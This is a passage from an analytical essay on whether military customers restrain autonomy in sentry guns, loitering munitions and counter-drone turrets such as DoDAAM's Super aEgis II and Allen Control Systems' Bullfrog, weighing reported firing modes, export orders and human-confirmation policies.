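Distrust of the software also fits, if that means distrust of its judgement. Samsung and Rafael could probably have made a gun that fires by itself. *Magic Bullets*, a U.S. Army article on artificial intelligence in weapons, calls it "trivial" to make a cheap automated system that detects, tracks and shoots a person, and says a hobbyist could do it in a garage. The hard part is shooting the right person, which DoDAAM's prospective users reportedly worried about.

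Three models are too few to show much about whether export buyers decide a gun's autonomy, and the evidence about them is thin. Boulanin and Verbruggen title one of their appendix tables "Robotic sentry weapons with autonomous engagement", but by their description only the Super aEgis II could fire by itself. If the SGR-A1 did have an unadvertised automatic mode, this difference between the two Korean guns would disappear.

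Research on armed forces in general gives better evidence that buyers are cautious. Boulanin and Verbruggen, who interviewed experts and reviewed the literature, list institutional resistance among the main obstacles to autonomy in weapons. Military personnel often doubt that autonomous systems are safe and reliable, and some see certain kinds of autonomy as a threat to their professional ethos. This finding, which does not depend on DoDAAM, makes the reported request seem ordinary.

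Some vendors also say their customers want a person involved in the use of force. Slijper (2019), in *Slippery Slope*, a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, asked 50 arms producers how they kept weapons under human control. One replied that it supported its "customers' view that there needs to be human input over the use of force". Slijper rated only four of the 50 as showing best practice, meaning they had clearly explained how a person stays in control.

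His table lists the Super aEgis II but records no statement from DoDAAM. If the firm had told the story of its cautious customers mainly to protect its image, a survey by a group campaigning against such weapons would have been an obvious chance to repeat it. Its silence is weak evidence against that explanation, though DoDAAM may have ignored the letter or lost interest in promoting the gun by then.

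### Weapons that buyers accept without confirmation

Once launched, Israel's Harpy drone operates with complete autonomy, circling over an area until it detects an enemy radar's signal and then diving into the radar. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, Israel has exported the Harpy and similar weapons to many countries. Since plenty of buyers have accepted a weapon that chooses its own target far from any supervisor, a general preference for less autonomy can't explain what happened to the Super aEgis II.

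Attacks on radar sites also kill people, so the important difference seems to be what the weapon looks for. An air defence radar transmits a signal that few civilian objects resemble, while a person at a fence shows only heat and movement, as a deer does. Sales of the Harpy, which attacks radars, are consistent with both legal caution and distrust of the software, because a radar is a lawful target that is easy to recognise. They are also consistent with fear for one's own people, who are rarely near an enemy radar.

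Like DoDAAM, the Harpy's maker added a way for people to approve attacks and kept an autonomous mode. The drone's two upgrades, the Harop and the Harpy NG, have both modes, and the autonomous one seems to be reserved for attacks on air defences. Boulanin and Verbruggen do not say why the maker added human approval. Customers may have asked for it, or the newer drones may have needed it because they could attack a wider range of targets.

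Customers have sometimes gone further and abandoned a weapon, partly because of its autonomy. The United States, Britain and Germany all worked on loitering weapons that could attack without an operator, but none got past research and development. Cost and technical problems contributed, but Boulanin and Verbruggen call the controversy over autonomous targeting a key reason. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

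This is a stronger case of buyers restraining autonomy than the Super aEgis II, because customers' doubts helped end whole programmes. But those customers limited only their own purchases. Other countries bought from Israel, which came to dominate the international market for this type of weapon once its competitors were gone.

The change to Britain's Brimstone missile was more like DoDAAM's revision. Brimstone's radar searches an assigned area for armoured vehicles, and no person chooses which one it hits. The Royal Air Force, the customer, had laser guidance added for legal reasons, because its rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to pick the target. The new version, Dual-Mode Brimstone, kept the autonomous mode.

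### The Bullfrog turret and its export customers

Allen Control Systems, a start-up in Austin, Texas, makes a newer kind of autonomous gun turret, the Bullfrog, which uses cameras and software to find and follow drones and aim a standard machine gun at them. In November 2025 the company announced contracts to deliver Bullfrogs to the armed forces of South Korea, DoDAAM's home country, and the United Arab Emirates, DoDAAM's best-documented customer. It didn't give quantities or prices, or say how firing would be controlled.

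Published descriptions of the Bullfrog turret differ on who fires it. Mathews (2025), who visited the firm for *Fortune*, wrote that the software aims so that a human can shoot. Army Recognition (2025), a defence news site, describes the version with the 7.62 mm M240 machine gun as keeping a "human-in-the-loop command to fire". But Sengupta, in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, calls the system fully autonomous with a human "on the loop", which would mean the operator only supervises. Defence Blog's *Bullfrog counter-drone turrets headed to South Korea and UAE* reports that, according to the company, the turret doesn't need continuous direct control by an operator.

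Flaherty reports in *Shooting UAVs* that American demonstrations showed the turret running the whole sequence from detection to "defeat" autonomously. Eric B, in the firearms blog post *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense*, writes that the turret has autonomous and semi-autonomous modes but that an operator authorises every engagement. Both accounts could be true of the same gun if "autonomous" describes the searching and aiming while a person still controls the shot, or if the demonstrations used a mode that customers don't get.

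The mode that South Korea and the Emirates will receive is not public. According to Army Recognition, the firm has not said which of the four Bullfrog variants each country ordered. Sengupta's sentence about a human on the loop describes the product in general. Human confirmation is the best guess because most accounts of the M240 version mention it, though the guess is weaker for the variants with heavier guns. An American export licence could also have required a particular mode, but there is no public evidence that one did.

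More is public about the American order. In July 2026 the firm announced that the US Marine Corps would fit Bullfrog to L-MADIS, an anti-drone system on two light vehicles that relies mainly on jamming. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) reports that the prototype contract is worth $6.2 million and that the turret shows its targets to an operator, who must approve each shot. The firm has reportedly also said that software protections prevent fully autonomous engagement.

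TechSpot notes that Pentagon policy requires such weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Having an operator approve each shot would satisfy that rule, but the rule doesn't require it. The policy is written evidence of the customer's caution that doesn't depend on the vendor's account. But Breaking Defense pointed out in a 2019 article about a proposed US Army turret that the Defense Secretary can waive the policy.

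The vendor may want to sell more autonomy than this. Steve Simoni, the firm's president, told Defense One (2025) that American forces need more autonomous defences against drones. He may have meant that they need more of these guns, or that the guns should do more by themselves. If he meant greater autonomy, Bullfrog fits the market-restraint story better than the Super aEgis II does, because the firm is openly pressing for autonomy while its customer keeps a person in control of firing.

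### A Korean gun built for missiles

The Emirates have also shown interest in the CIWS-II, a naval gun that almost certainly has to fire by itself. The Korean firm LIG Nex1 is developing it to shoot down missiles and drones at the last moment. BizHankook's *UAE Shows Unusual Interest in CIWS-II Currently Under Development by LIG Nex1* reports that Korea's arms procurement agency, DAPA, disclosed the interest and said the two sides had discussed the gun several times. DAPA has a reason to make its project look popular, and the Emirates don't seem to have confirmed anything. The project has a budget of about 350 billion won, and DAPA plans to complete development by 2027 and deploy the gun by 2030.

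BizHankook does not describe the gun's firing modes, but the Korean navy wants it to stop missiles that fly at Mach 2 or faster, about 680 metres a second. At that speed a missile covers its last 2 km in about three seconds. Nobody could approve each target in that time, so the navy has little choice over how autonomous the gun is. A crew could still authorise the gun in advance and switch it off, as with the Phalanx that Korean ships already carry.

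LIG Nex1's gun could also defend runways and command posts on land. An Emirati air base might then have one gun that fires at missiles automatically and another that requires a password before firing at a person. The two settings would not conflict, and the arrangement roughly fits the pattern of the Harpy's sales. It suggests that the Emirates' reported choice in 2015 was about shooting at people at a fence and was not a general rule against automatic fire.

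Not every new Korean gun is moving in this direction, since an operator still fires the remote weapon station that Kyeongin Tech is developing.

### Whether drones reverse the pressure

Drones have given Gulf customers a reason to want faster guns. Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) reports that in the American war with Iran, US forces have relied on interceptors that can cost about $4 million to stop Shahed drones that can cost about $35,000. Allen Control Systems claims that Bullfrog can destroy a drone for as little as $10. At roughly a dollar a round, $10 buys about ten rounds, or less than a second of fire, so the claim depends on excellent aim. It also leaves out the price of the turret.

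Most of the evidence that this demand extends to autonomy comes from people who sell it. Military Embedded Systems' *Middle East conflicts drive surge in demand for autonomous targeting systems* (2026) relies mainly on Bryan Bockmon, chief executive of AimLock, an American maker of targeting systems. He claims the conflicts have "fundamentally changed the pace" at which armed forces adopt autonomous defences, and mentions many direct sales to partner countries, including some in the Middle East. He names no customer and no firing mode. "Autonomous targeting" would also cover a gun that finds and aims at targets itself but needs a person to fire, so a surge in demand for it does not show that buyers have stopped asking for human confirmation.

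The argument about speed is still serious. The M240 version of Bullfrog has an effective range of about 800 metres. A small drone flying at 40 metres a second crosses that distance in 20 seconds, while a walking person would take about nine minutes.

| Where the turret first sees the drone | Time until the drone arrives | Time before the drone comes within range |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 m | 37.5 seconds | 17.5 seconds |
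| 800 m | 20 seconds | none |
| 200 m, from behind a building | 5 seconds | none |

The 45-second routine suited to people at a fence would be too slow in every row. If the operator instead needs five seconds to look and press a button once, confirmation doesn't delay firing when the turret sees the drone at 1,500 metres, because the approval comes before the gun can usefully fire. At 800 metres, confirmation uses up a quarter of the firing time, and at 200 metres it uses up all of it.

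Much depends on how far away the cameras can detect a drone, and the public figures are poor. Eric B gives a detection range of up to 1,500 metres, but Army Recognition gives the same figure for the firing range of the 12.7 mm version, so he may have confused the two.

When many drones attack a single turret at once, the gun may run out of time before its operator does. Suppose ten drones approach together and the turret needs three seconds to turn to, aim at and hit each one. It can hit six in the 20 seconds that they are within range. An operator who approves one target every three seconds, starting when the drones are 1,500 metres away, has approved five before the first comes within range and stays ahead of the gun. With four turrets, the guns could hit 24 drones in those 20 seconds, but one operator could approve only about 12 in the whole time the drones are in sight. These timings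 are guesses, but they suggest that pressure to remove the operator comes from short sight lines and from giving one person too many guns. More operators or better cameras would relieve much of it.

An army could also approve a group of drones, or every drone in one sector for the next minute. Fortem, an American firm, makes drones that catch other drones in nets. The customer authorises the hunt and the drone does the rest. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) quotes Adam Robertson, Fortem's co-founder, saying that "without exception, our customers want a human in that loop". Robertson is a vendor and said this before the war with Iran, but his drones don't shoot at people, so his customers' caution evidently went beyond the fear of killing the wrong person.

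Even a machine gun aimed at the sky calls for caution. Bullfrog's M240 fires 14 rounds a second, and those that miss may land several kilometres away, which puts staff and neighbours at risk at an air base in a city. The gun could also shoot down the base's own drones. Allen Control Systems has launched an optical system for telling friendly drones from hostile ones, presumably because customers worry about this.

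It would be a reversal if a customer that once insisted on human confirmation now bought guns without it, but no such case seems to be public. More likely, buyers will accept automatic fire against drones, at least in an emergency, but still want a person to approve shots at people. The Harpy's sales suggest that they would see no contradiction in this.

The same turret can be used against both drones and people on the ground. According to TechSpot, footage published by Allen Control Systems shows its Bullfrog turret switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground, with no visible safeguard against targeting people. An army could buy automatic fire because drones leave no time for a human decision, and end up with a sentry gun that can fire at people by itself. Whether the automatic mode applied only to drones would depend on what the software allowed and who could change it.

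### A mode left in the software

Vendors can put more or less in the way of a customer who changes its mind.

| How the gun is built | What an army must do to get automatic fire |
|---|---|
| Automatic mode in a menu | Change the setting |
| Automatic mode behind a lock that the maker controls | Persuade the maker to open it, or break the lock |
| Software that finds, tracks and aims, but no automatic mode | Add and test code that gives the firing command |
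| No software for finding targets | Buy or build most of the system |

The Super aEgis II, with its three modes, probably belongs in the first or second row. The SGR-A1 and Sentry Tech belong in the third if the reports about them are right. Bullfrog could belong in the second or third, because "software protections" might mean that the firm locked a mode or that it never wrote one. An ordinary remote weapon station belongs in the fourth.

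Leaving a mode out of a gun restrains the army that buys it mostly because adding the mode later requires other people's help. Engineers must write and test the code, the maker may refuse, and a government may have to license the export of the new software. This takes time and gives each person involved a chance to object, whereas one commander can change a menu setting alone.

But the step from the third row to automatic fire may be small. Once software can find a person, follow them and aim, only the command to fire is missing. Breaking Defense reported that critics made this point about ATLAS, a US Army project to have software find targets for a vehicle's gun and aim at them. They argued that the army could easily modify it to bypass human control.

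According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), Bruce Jette, then the US Army's head of acquisition, wanted a tank turret that could tell a Volkswagen from an infantry fighting vehicle and then "shoot it", with an interface for any "safety concerns" to be added once the system worked. He and his staff later clarified the remarks. A gun developed that way already works without a human operator, so removing the operator would return it to a state that its engineers had already tested. DoDAAM's turret, originally designed to carry out the whole engagement by itself, seems to have had a similar history.

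A buyer who never wanted automatic fire could have asked for a gun without it, but no customer seems to have done so. Perhaps nobody thought of it, or removing the mode would have cost extra. Buyers may also have kept the mode because their officers wanted to decide for themselves when the gun should fire on its own. The setting they chose for a quiet fence in 2015 is weak evidence of what they would choose during an assault.
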